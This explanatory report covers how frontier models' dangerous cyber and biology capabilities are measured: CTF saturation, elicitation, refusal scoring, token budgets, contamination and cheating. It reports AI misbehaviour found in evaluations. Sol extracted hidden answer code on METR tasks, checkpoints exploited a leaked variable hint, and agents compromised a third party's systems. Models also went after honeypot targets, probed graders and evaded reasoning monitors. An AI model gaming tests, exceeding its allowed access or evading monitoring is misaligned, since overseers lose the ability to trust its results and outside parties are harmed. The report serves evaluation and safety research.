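Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. For a CTF suite, the question is whether solving puzzles amounts to carrying out attacks. Some frameworks assume the two are closely linked. According to a table that Jackson and colleagues compiled, Meta's framework lists expert-level CTF skill as the capability that would enable a fully automated break-in at a company with up-to-date security.

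OpenAI itself was more sceptical in November 2025, writing that CTF puzzles test "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills". They don't test the other skills needed to run a campaign, such as inventing false identities, phishing, blending in with normal activity and adapting when defenders respond.

Unlike a CTF player, an attacker has to decide where to look in a huge program, and most leads go nowhere. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark is closer to an attacker's task, because models must find and exploit unknown flaws in current commercial software and hardware. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, compared with 96.7% of the CTF puzzles. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because designers can make a benchmark as hard as they like, and some of the FrontierCyber challenges may have no findable solution. But many of the challenges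 Sol failed were solvable. OpenAI reports that in a later comparison on 226 challenges, Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86.

Real networks are full of noise, such as old files, forgotten accounts and irrelevant machines. Even OpenAI's cyber range has less of it than a network that people have used for years, so the best attack route is easier to spot.

Irregular also has a set of short "atomic" challenges, on which it scores evasion (avoiding detection by defenders) separately from other hacking skills. The figures below are average success rates from four of OpenAI's system cards.

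| Model | Network attack | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| Astra (September 2026) | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The mix of challenges changed after November, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. Even so, scores on the two skills closest to CTF puzzles rose to the ceiling, while evasion scores barely changed. An attacker who is caught half the time would struggle to run a long operation against a watchful company.

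The UK AI Security Institute's results point the same way. Sol completed the Institute's 32-step corporate attack simulation in 7 of 10 attempts but never completed a second simulation, Doing Life, where its best attempts reached step 21 of 23. The Institute considered the two similar in overall difficulty, but Doing Life had antivirus software on every machine and outdated protocols switched off. If the simulations had been equally hard for Sol, a 7-to-0 gap in this direction would occur only about 0.15% of the time. The extra protection is a plausible cause, although the simulations also differed in other ways.

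OpenAI's own cyber range included a scenario with active defences, and GPT-5.5 was the first model to pass it. But a pass required only one success in 16 trials, and a model that set off too many alarms was only locked out temporarily. A real security team would be unlikely to let an intruder keep trying after 15 failures.

Small error rates compound over a long attack. If a model completed each step of a 32-step attack 96.7% of the time and couldn't retry, it would finish the attack only about 34% of the time. Models can often retry, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows why a puzzle score can't be used as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

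This confusion is widespread in safety testing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the share of binary outcomes, such as harmful or harmless. They object to treating these shares as probabilities of harm, because the shares depend on which prompts the designer chose and do not reflect severity. Many of the benchmarks they discuss concern toxic or biased text rather than hacking, but the criticism applies equally to a CTF score.

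CTF puzzles still measure part of an attacker's skill, though models can master that part well before the rest. An attacker needs to find flaws and write exploits, and models that do better on the puzzles have generally done better on realistic tasks too. On ExploitGym, where models must turn 869 known flaws in real software into working exploits, OpenAI found that Sol did better than Terra and Terra did better than Luna, the same order as on the CTF set.

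### GPT-5.6 Sol's split result

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a model whose success on puzzles didn't carry over to real attacks. It scored 96.7% on the CTF set but never built a complete working exploit in VulnLMP, OpenAI's long-running test on real, widely used software.

VulnLMP tests the work that a puzzle's author normally does for the player. The model gets the source code of hardened targets, including browsers, and supporting software that lets it pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days. It has to choose where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a promising flaw into something an attacker could use. OpenAI counted a crash only as a lead. For stronger credit, the model had to either produce a reproducible result and prove its security impact to a verifier outside its control, or demonstrate an "exploit primitive", a building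 block for an attack such as a way to read or alter a program's memory or redirect what the program does.

Sol sustained research for several days, reproduced crashes, explained their causes and obtained controlled primitives in some hardened targets. It obtained a primitive from one memory flaw that GPT-5.5 had only used to crash the program. It did not combine these results into a full exploit chain, the series of exploits that takes an attacker from first contact to control of the system. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more work and how to develop them, rather than to a narrow search.

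OpenAI treated the result as evidence both that Sol was High and that it was not Critical. These two readings are compatible. To use another set of invented numbers, suppose the estimates before the test are 30% for below High, 60% for High and 10% for Critical. Suppose also that models at these levels have a 5%, 60% and 10% chance, respectively, of getting this far and no further. The result then changes the estimates to about 4%, 94% and 3%.

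Sol's failure is meaningful evidence against Critical, because Sol had source code, plenty of computing power and a system for checking its findings, all of which should make the task easier than an unaided attack on closed software. But the result is only a lower bound on Sol's capability, and a human expert could supply judgement. Critical requires exploits "without human intervention", so the failure is evidence that Sol doesn't meet the threshold as worded, though it is much less reassuring about what a skilled team could do with Sol's help.

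VulnLMP also addresses only half of the definition. A model can also reach Critical by carrying out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, and these strategies might rely on stolen passwords or deceived employees instead of new software flaws. OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.5, which passed 14 of the 15 cyber-range scenarios, couldn't yet devise and execute such strategies, citing its limited ability to find and exploit new flaws. That argument holds only if the strategies require new flaws. Sol's failure on Doing Life is more direct evidence about its ability to carry out such strategies, but it comes from only ten attempts on one small network.

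Later results support the use of a harder test. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra had built a full chain of exploits against a hardened browser and another that gave it complete control of a hardened operating system. These tests used a different set-up from VulnLMP, which OpenAI retired at the same time, so the comparison isn't exact. But tasks of this type left room for Astra to show a large advance over Sol, while the CTF set had only 3.3 percentage points left to gain.

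### Adding up several results

Several passes count as separate pieces of evidence only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose a model passes three tests like the fresh one in the first example, each with a likelihood ratio of 9.9. If the errors are independent, the ratios can be multiplied, and the three passes raise a 20% estimate to more than 99%. But if the same 10% of incapable models pass all three tests, perhaps because none of the tests has live defenders, the first pass raises the estimate to about 71% and the other two add nothing. Failures can overlap in the same way, for instance when every tester gives the model the same inadequate tools.

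Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to handle such overlaps. This is a diagram in which each variable has a probability and arrows show which variables influence others. An analyst could enter test scores, expert opinions and reports of real attacks, and the network would update every linked estimate. Jackson and colleagues prefer this to the yes-or-no cut-offs in current frameworks, which treat a model just above the line as risky and one just below it as safe. They also argue that no single benchmark can show whether a model has crossed an intolerable risk threshold.

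The numbers for such a network are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts often disagree and that a network needs constant upkeep. Their worked example is phishing, while the concern with Sol is exploit development. A network based on guesses could look more precise than it is. Still, to build even a rough version, a developer would have to state how often it expects an incapable model to pass each test, which would make a saturated test easy to spot.

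### Saturated suites as early screens

A saturated suite can still be worth running because it is cheap and automatic, and a failure remains informative. In the invented example, failing the saturated test lowers the estimate from 20% to about 2%, which may be enough to spare a developer days of expensive testing. Jackson and colleagues similarly consider simple question-and-answer benchmarks useful for testing early in development and for noticing when a new version has got worse. An unexpected drop on puzzles that older models solved easily can also indicate a broken tool or a model that is refusing to cooperate.

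A screen is more useful the more often models fail it, because those models can skip the harder tests. With the same invented figures, only about 8% of models would fail the saturated test, compared with 72% for the fresh one. A developer testing its strongest new model would nearly always have to run the harder tests too. The screen is more useful for small or unfinished models, which fail more often.

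OpenAI used its CTF set this way when it extended Sol's Critical rule-out to Terra and Luna, partly because they scored lower. The inference assumes that the models rank in the same order on puzzles as they do in their ability to attack hardened software. This is more credible because they also rank in that order on ExploitGym, which requires working exploits. A small model with specialised training in exploit development might score below Sol on a broad set of puzzles but outperform it at attacking a browser, in which case the inference would fail.

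## Drawing out the model's full ability

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed in a test and what it could have done with better elicitation, and it can be large. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluator METR found that elicitation affected results much more than model version did on certain agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

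Testers can nearly always raise a score further, so they need a stopping point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets that point at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but doesn't say how much effort that is. The gap between a test score and what an attacker could achieve therefore depends on the threat model, because a lone criminal and a state agency with its own engineers would get different results from the same model.

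Testers also need to avoid supplying the ability they are testing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French. It is fair to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to include a French dictionary in the prompt. In a hacking test, telling the model which file contains the flaw would be much like giving it the dictionary.

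### Three ways to score a refusal

Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a simple grader marks a refusal as a wrong answer. One of the biology tests that OpenAI gave Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%, or 48 correct answers. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 correct. OpenAI also reported a score of 90.00%, or 54 correct, which counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes. Whether Astra reached the threshold therefore depended on how refusals were scored. Of the 22 questions it didn't get right, it refused 16, at least in part, and got six wrong.

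The testing organisation SecureBio leaves refusals out of the total instead. Applied to this test, that method gives 38 out of 44.

| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Score | Against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 38/60 = 63.3% | Below |
| Leave out | 38/44 = 86.4% | Above |
| Count as right | 54/60 = 90.0% | Above |

None of these scores measures what Astra knew about the 16 questions it refused. It needed to answer ten of them correctly to reach the threshold. Guessing among the four options would have given it about four correct answers, for a total of 70%. If it knew these topics as well as the others, it would have got about 14 right, for a total of 86%. Leaving refusals out amounts to assuming that the refused questions are no harder than the rest. This is plausible here, so Astra was probably above the threshold, but the published scores can't confirm it.

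OpenAI ran three other tests for the High threshold in biology. Astra scored above the cut-off on two and below it on the third, whether refusals counted as right or wrong. Counting refusals as right therefore raised Astra's passes from two of the four tests to three.

Each method breaks down if a model refuses everything, because the model would score 0%, 100% or get no score. Counting refusals as right is the cautious choice when a developer wants to rule a capability out, and OpenAI calls the result a "conservative upper bound". But this bound accounts only for refusals, and some of Astra's six wrong answers might have been right with a better prompt. Counting refusals as right can also make a model look more capable just because it refuses more often. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported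 scores mostly to safety training.

Excluding refusals from scoring can inflate the score of a model that answers only a few questions. In April 2026, SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a test on human pathogens, and it answered almost every question and scored 64.7%. Two older models, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4, scored higher on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 refused over 90%. The few questions Opus 4 answered may have been easier than the rest.

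It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal, either. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to help and then gave a correct answer. On one task it made a refusal statement in every run but still earned some credit. Leaving out those runs discards direct evidence of ability, so testers should read the responses as well as count them. For another set of tasks, SecureBio published one score that counted refusals as zero and another that excluded them, so readers can at least see how much the choice matters.

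### What a helpful-only model settles

Testers can avoid this scoring problem by using a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained or configured not to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task that involved evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The version of Sol intended for launch refused the task outright, so testers could not have learned how capable the model was from its refusals, however they scored them. The helpful-only version set a new high score.

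Testing a helpful-only model can also strengthen the evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI ran a helpful-only version of Astra on its new tests for the Critical threshold in biology. On a test of predicting protein function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the standard version scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test of predicting how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the standard version scored 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Both versions fell short on both tests, so refusals can't explain Astra's failure to reach the thresholds. Because the helpful-only version did slightly worse on the first test, it is safest to run both versions and keep the higher score.

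Testing a helpful-only model shows whether the standard model was unwilling or unable to do a task. On the 60-question test, this would have resolved the 16 unknown results. It can't compensate for poor tools or a small computing budget, and it doesn't show how the public version will behave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly disabled the cyber safeguards on the models it tested for hacking ability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on.

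A model might also deliberately underperform. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to rule this out before they treat a low score as evidence of limited ability.

### Better tools and prompts

Weak tools or prompts can make even a willing model look incapable. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training. They covered five kinds:

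- tools such as a web browser;
- better prompts;
- scaffolding, meaning programs that organise the model's work, for instance by dividing it among several copies;
- methods of choosing between candidate answers;
- better data for fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

To compare such different techniques, Davidson and colleagues asked how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same improvement:

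compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the model, and *C′* is the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without the technique. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. For example, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and maths, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computing power. The extra training the techniques required typically used less than 1% as much computing power as the original training.

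Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they don't place high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains applied only to one kind of task. The figures are also dated, because current models reason at length and use tools as standard, so testers now get part of these gains automatically. Still, a cheap new technique can make a test result out of date without any change to the model, which is one argument for safety margins in frameworks.

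Tools affect scores on some tests more than others. On SecureBio's test of rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% with or without Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. Tools matter more for finding flaws in a browser, because the work requires running and inspecting programs. When OpenAI's experts tested Astra on real software, they gave it debuggers, web access and up to 64 subagents. Testers should give a model the tools that an attacker would have, try several set-ups and report the best result.

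### Larger token budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model can process in each attempt. Until late 2025 the limit rarely affected hacking results, because most models got stuck long before they reached it. AISI and Irregular then reran some of their private hacking tasks with much higher limits, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

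Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which could move it across a capability threshold. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. On the same trend, another 10 points would take about 180 million tokens. The trend must eventually flatten because no success rate can exceed 100%, but testing is needed to find where.

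McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for that point. They analysed ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They measured how fast each model was still improving at the limit:

*g* = [*y*(limit) − *y*(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the success rate in per cent at a given token budget, so *g* is the improvement in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if *g* was at least 1, and all ten models met this threshold.

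This is a low bar, because each model made 355 attempts and two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would be enough to clear it. The result shows that no model had reached its limit at 50 million tokens, but it doesn't show that every model would gain much from a larger budget.

The benefit varied widely on other tests. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget beyond the usual published level, scores rose by about 12 points on two difficult tests, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, though the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on two software-engineering tests rose by 1.3 points or less, but this may be because their usual budgets, 7 million and 16 million tokens, were already large enough. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suspects that extra computing power helps most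 when a model can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit. If so, hacking is one of the fields where a small budget most understates a model's ability.

A token limit also restricts the length of the tasks a model can finish. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, its 32-step attack simulation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the simulation with a limit below 30 million tokens. In AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, one that takes a person twice as long takes a model roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

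The token limit has a large effect on a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, AISI's estimate for the leading models rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the limit also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. According to The Decoder, AISI's time horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days at the lower limit but every 40 to 50 days at the higher one. A developer that keeps its old limit may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

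### Choosing the budget

A large token budget can be affordable. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which is trivial for a company deciding whether to release a leading AI system. Harder tests cost more. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run on an AISI cyber range costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

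To choose a limit, Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to work, falls as more succeed, then rises again as hopeless attempts run for longer. AISI suggests that testers look for the low point. An invented example shows the danger in stopping there:

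| Spending per attempt | Successes in 20 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $40 |
| $10 | 8 | $25 |
| $30 | 10 | $60 |

The expected cost per success is lowest at $10 per attempt, where the model succeeds 40% of the time and each success costs $25 on average. At $30 per attempt, it succeeds half the time, and each success costs $60. A criminal trying to save money might stop at $10 per attempt, but a state agency that wants access to a particular network would hardly mind paying $60 for a success. To rule out a capability, testers should keep raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" along these lines.

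Time limits can mislead in the same way. In OpenAI's expert-led test, Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit chain against a browser, so it would have failed a one-day test.

### More attempts at each task

Testers can use a fixed token budget for one long attempt or split it across several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting it helped most with self-contained questions and least when the model had to build up work in a persistent environment, as it does in most hacking.

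They also let models submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. On the five benchmarks where they studied this, the average gain over the first submission ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it didn't.

Testers should give the model the feedback that a real user would get. An attacker who tries an exploit can often see at once whether it worked, so feedback is realistic in most hacking tests. Someone following biological advice, however, might have to wait weeks to learn whether an experiment worked.

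Allowing extra attempts can also overstate a model's usefulness, because a user who can't recognise the good answer among them won't benefit from it. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

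### Training for the task and testing later checkpoints

Some abilities may appear only after fine-tuning. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning finds hidden abilities. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then used fine-tuning to try to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of that ability each fine-tuning method missed.

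Fine-tuning on good examples worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject often recovered performance in others too. But when the examples came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the hidden level no matter how many Greenblatt and colleagues used.

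Without good examples, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. But it worked poorly in maths when the model's visible answers were so bad that it rarely produced a correct one to learn from.

These were small models with artificial locks, and natural gaps may be harder to close. In a toy experiment, unlocking models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that acquired it later. The results also suggest that fine-tuning will be least reliable near the most severe thresholds. For hacking, expert examples of attacks on hardened systems are scarce. A test can reward success automatically, but a model that almost never succeeds gets few rewards.

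Whether testers should fine-tune a model depends on who they are worried about. A customer who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model, but anyone who steals it can, as can anyone who downloads it if the developer has published it. For those threats, a test without fine-tuning leaves out something the attacker could easily do.

Developers also often test a checkpoint, a version saved before training is complete, so that they have results before launch. More training may add abilities that the tested version lacked. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier one. Ten attempts each are too few to show how large the difference is, but the later checkpoint also completed a second range that the earlier one couldn't. Developers should therefore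 repeat the most important tests on the version they intend to release.

### Elicitation near the ceiling and on hard tests

Better elicitation can raise the score on a saturated test only slightly. Suppose a better set-up doubles a model's odds of success on every task, and all the tasks in a test are equally hard. Sol's score on OpenAI's CTF set would rise from 96.7% to 98.3%, while Astra's score on Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark would rise from 38% to 55%.

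Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so that test can't show what more effort would add. AISI faces the same problem with the hacking tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. Without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but a developer couldn't use scores obtained under the limit to rule out a dangerous capability.

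The gap may be largest on hard new tests, because long tasks need the most tokens and testers have had little time to find the best tools and prompts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on FrontierCyber, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. If difficulty alone explained the failures, Astra should have done better on Medium than on Hard. The difficulty ratings Irregular assigned in advance may not match how hard the challenges are for models, or the set-up may have suited some targets better than others. To find out, testers would have to read the failed runs and repeat some with different tools and larger budgets.

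Gains from better elicitation are also hard to detect when a model almost never succeeds. If Astra's chance of solving each of the seven Elite challenges rose from 1% to 2%, its most likely score would still be zero. Credit for partial progress can reveal such gains earlier. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but it got through 16 of the 32 steps on average. A pass-or-fail score would have been zero with any set-up that didn't get it through all 32 steps.

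## Checking a high score for contamination, leaks and cheating

A high score can overstate a model's ability. The model may have seen the test's questions or answers in its training data, which is called contamination. The test files may leak part of the answer. The model may also cheat, earning credit without doing the task the testers set. A developer should check for all three before treating a high score as evidence of a dangerous capability.

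### Recalled flaws on ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working exploits. For each one, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw, but no working exploit. The grader checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to making the engine run code of the attacker's choice. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the flaws, while the other eight models tested, all publicly available, achieved it on none under the same conditions. By September, Astra had a perfect score.

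OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated this result. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw published in 2023 but failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, published in 2024, and used that one to achieve code execution. ExploitBench's code-execution check confirms that the attacker's code ran, but not which flaw it used.

Lee and Brumley tried to prevent models from earning credit for memorised exploits. Their grader runs each submission in three rounds and randomises the conditions each time, so details copied from a published write-up stop working. A later audit found 429 submissions that relied on fixed values, and none had earned credit. Lee and Brumley saw models recall general techniques, much as human experts do, and didn't claim to have ruled out memorisation. Randomising the conditions works against copying, but it can't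 detect a model adapting what it knows about a flaw, as Astra did with a second one.

An attacker can use published flaws against software that nobody has updated, so a model's ability to recall them is relevant to OpenAI's High threshold. But it is very weak evidence of Critical capability, which involves finding zero-days in hardened systems.

### Twenty flaws from after the cutoff

OpenAI then built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The post's main table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%, but a footnote attributes that score to a limit of 300 turns (rounds of reasoning and tool use). Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

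The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure contamination, because the two tests differ in other ways:

- The new test requires full code execution, while the original gives partial credit. A model that only reached and triggered each flaw would earn 5 of the 16 points, or 31%.
- The original score combines the best results from five attempts. The new one is presumably an average over attempts, since 39% of 20 isn't a whole number.
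- Some of the new flaws may not permit full code execution under the test conditions, so the ceiling may be below 100%.

A tester can partly separate contamination from difficulty by comparing two models:

excess fall = (old score − new score) for the suspect model − (old score − new score) for a comparison model

Ideally, the comparison model's training data would predate the old questions. If the new questions are just harder, both models' scores should fall by similar amounts. Sol is an imperfect comparison because it may have seen the old flaws too. Its score fell by 67 points, from 78.5% to 11.5%, and Astra's fell by 61, from 100% to 39%. These results don't suggest that contamination helped Astra more than Sol, but Astra's fall might have been larger if its old score hadn't been capped at 100%. The new set also has only 20 flaws, so the margin of error on Astra's 39% could be as large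 as 21 points either way.

The new test produced stronger evidence of Critical capability despite the lower score, because Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Astra could not have recalled these from published reports, and finding unknown flaws is much closer to what the Critical definition describes.

Models can still score high on new questions. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports on an updated version of SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). The test used 12 real exploits reported after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models tested. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts each, and it is unlikely to have done so by remembering the published exploits. With so few tasks, though, its true success rate on similar contracts could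 be as low as 78%.

### A variable name that gave away the answer

One of OpenAI's biology tests showed a model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the instructions didn't say so. OpenAI found from transcripts that some interim checkpoints of its models had worked this out from an environment variable (a setting the model could read) whose name contained "single_true".

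This hint could raise a model's score substantially. If a model gets credit only for naming exactly the right set of proteins, guessing among the 31 possible non-empty sets would score about 3%. A model that knows that exactly one protein binds can guess among five and score 20%, without any knowledge of biology. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 30%.

The leak didn't raise Astra's score above the threshold, because both the standard and helpful-only versions scored 0.0%. A model that named one protein at random would score higher. Astra may have been naming several proteins or none, in which case the score is weak evidence about its knowledge of biology. OpenAI retired the test, partly because of the leak.

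ExploitBench has a leak that its designers knew about. Many of the patches include a small test that triggers the flaw, which gives away some of the lower steps. Lee and Brumley left these tests in and based their main conclusions on the higher steps. This is reasonable, but a single percentage that averages all the steps still includes credit for the ones the tests give away.

### Cheating and METR's time horizon

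The clearest example of cheating that distorted a result comes from METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, so it is the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) set out the method and found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR times skilled people on most of the tasks and estimates the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

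P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success.

A ten-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about ten hours. It doesn't mean that a model can work alone for that long, and models usually finish much faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the human times are probably too long, because the people METR timed knew less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day.

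METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

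| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Scoring attempts in which the model cheated raises a similar problem to scoring refusals. Counting such an attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which METR couldn't know, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. As a result, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Even the lowest estimate may be too high, because METR counted any cheating it missed as success.

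METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from other OpenAI benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol fell short of the Critical threshold in AI self-improvement.

### The checks, in order

**Transcript review.** Transcripts revealed the hint in the variable name, and testers can read them without rerunning anything. Testers should include transcripts from failures and interim checkpoints, since a later model may exploit the same weakness in ways that are harder to notice. When there are too many to read, a program can flag suspicious ones for people to examine. Lee and Brumley's audit of 615 runs flagged 19 cases in which models probed the grader or tried to gain extra privileges, and two in which they tried to write files outside the permitted folder.

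Transcripts may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were explicitly asked to evade monitoring. A model can also recall an answer without writing down where it came from, so a clean transcript doesn't rule out contamination.

A developer can search its training data for a test's text. Outsiders usually lack access to that data, but they can try a membership test, which checks a model's behaviour for signs that its training data included a particular text. Either method can show exposure without showing how much it raised the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites warnings that exposure can make models seem better at handling new problems than they are, unless testers protect, update or redesign their tests. Using new test items addresses the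 problem directly, but only until a later model's training data includes them.

Testers can reduce the risk of contamination by writing new tasks and never publishing them. SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, uses 262 compiled files from 19 privately developed programs. Astra solved 88.0% of these tasks on a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. This is evidence that Astra's advance was real, but files from the same program may have much in common, so it is weaker evidence than 262 independent tasks would provide. Given four attempts, Astra solved 99.2%, so the test was nearly saturated the first time OpenAI reported it.

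**Sealing the test environment** off from the internet helps stop a model from looking up a published exploit or attacking something other than its assigned target. OpenAI tested Astra on an offline version of ExploitGym that doesn't let the model install software during the run. Sealing also protects outsiders. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring.

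OpenAI also built a "honeypot" test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests in OpenAI's first report, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but METR warned after testing Sol that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. Testers therefore still need to block shortcuts even when a model behaves well in a honeypot.

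Evaluators can check a high score by verifying that the model solved each task by the intended route. ExploitGym requires a model to use the flaw that the task specifies, and a second AI agent, the judge, examines the model's work to check that it did. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models captured the flag on the original 898 tasks, and how often they did so through the intended flaw.

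| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

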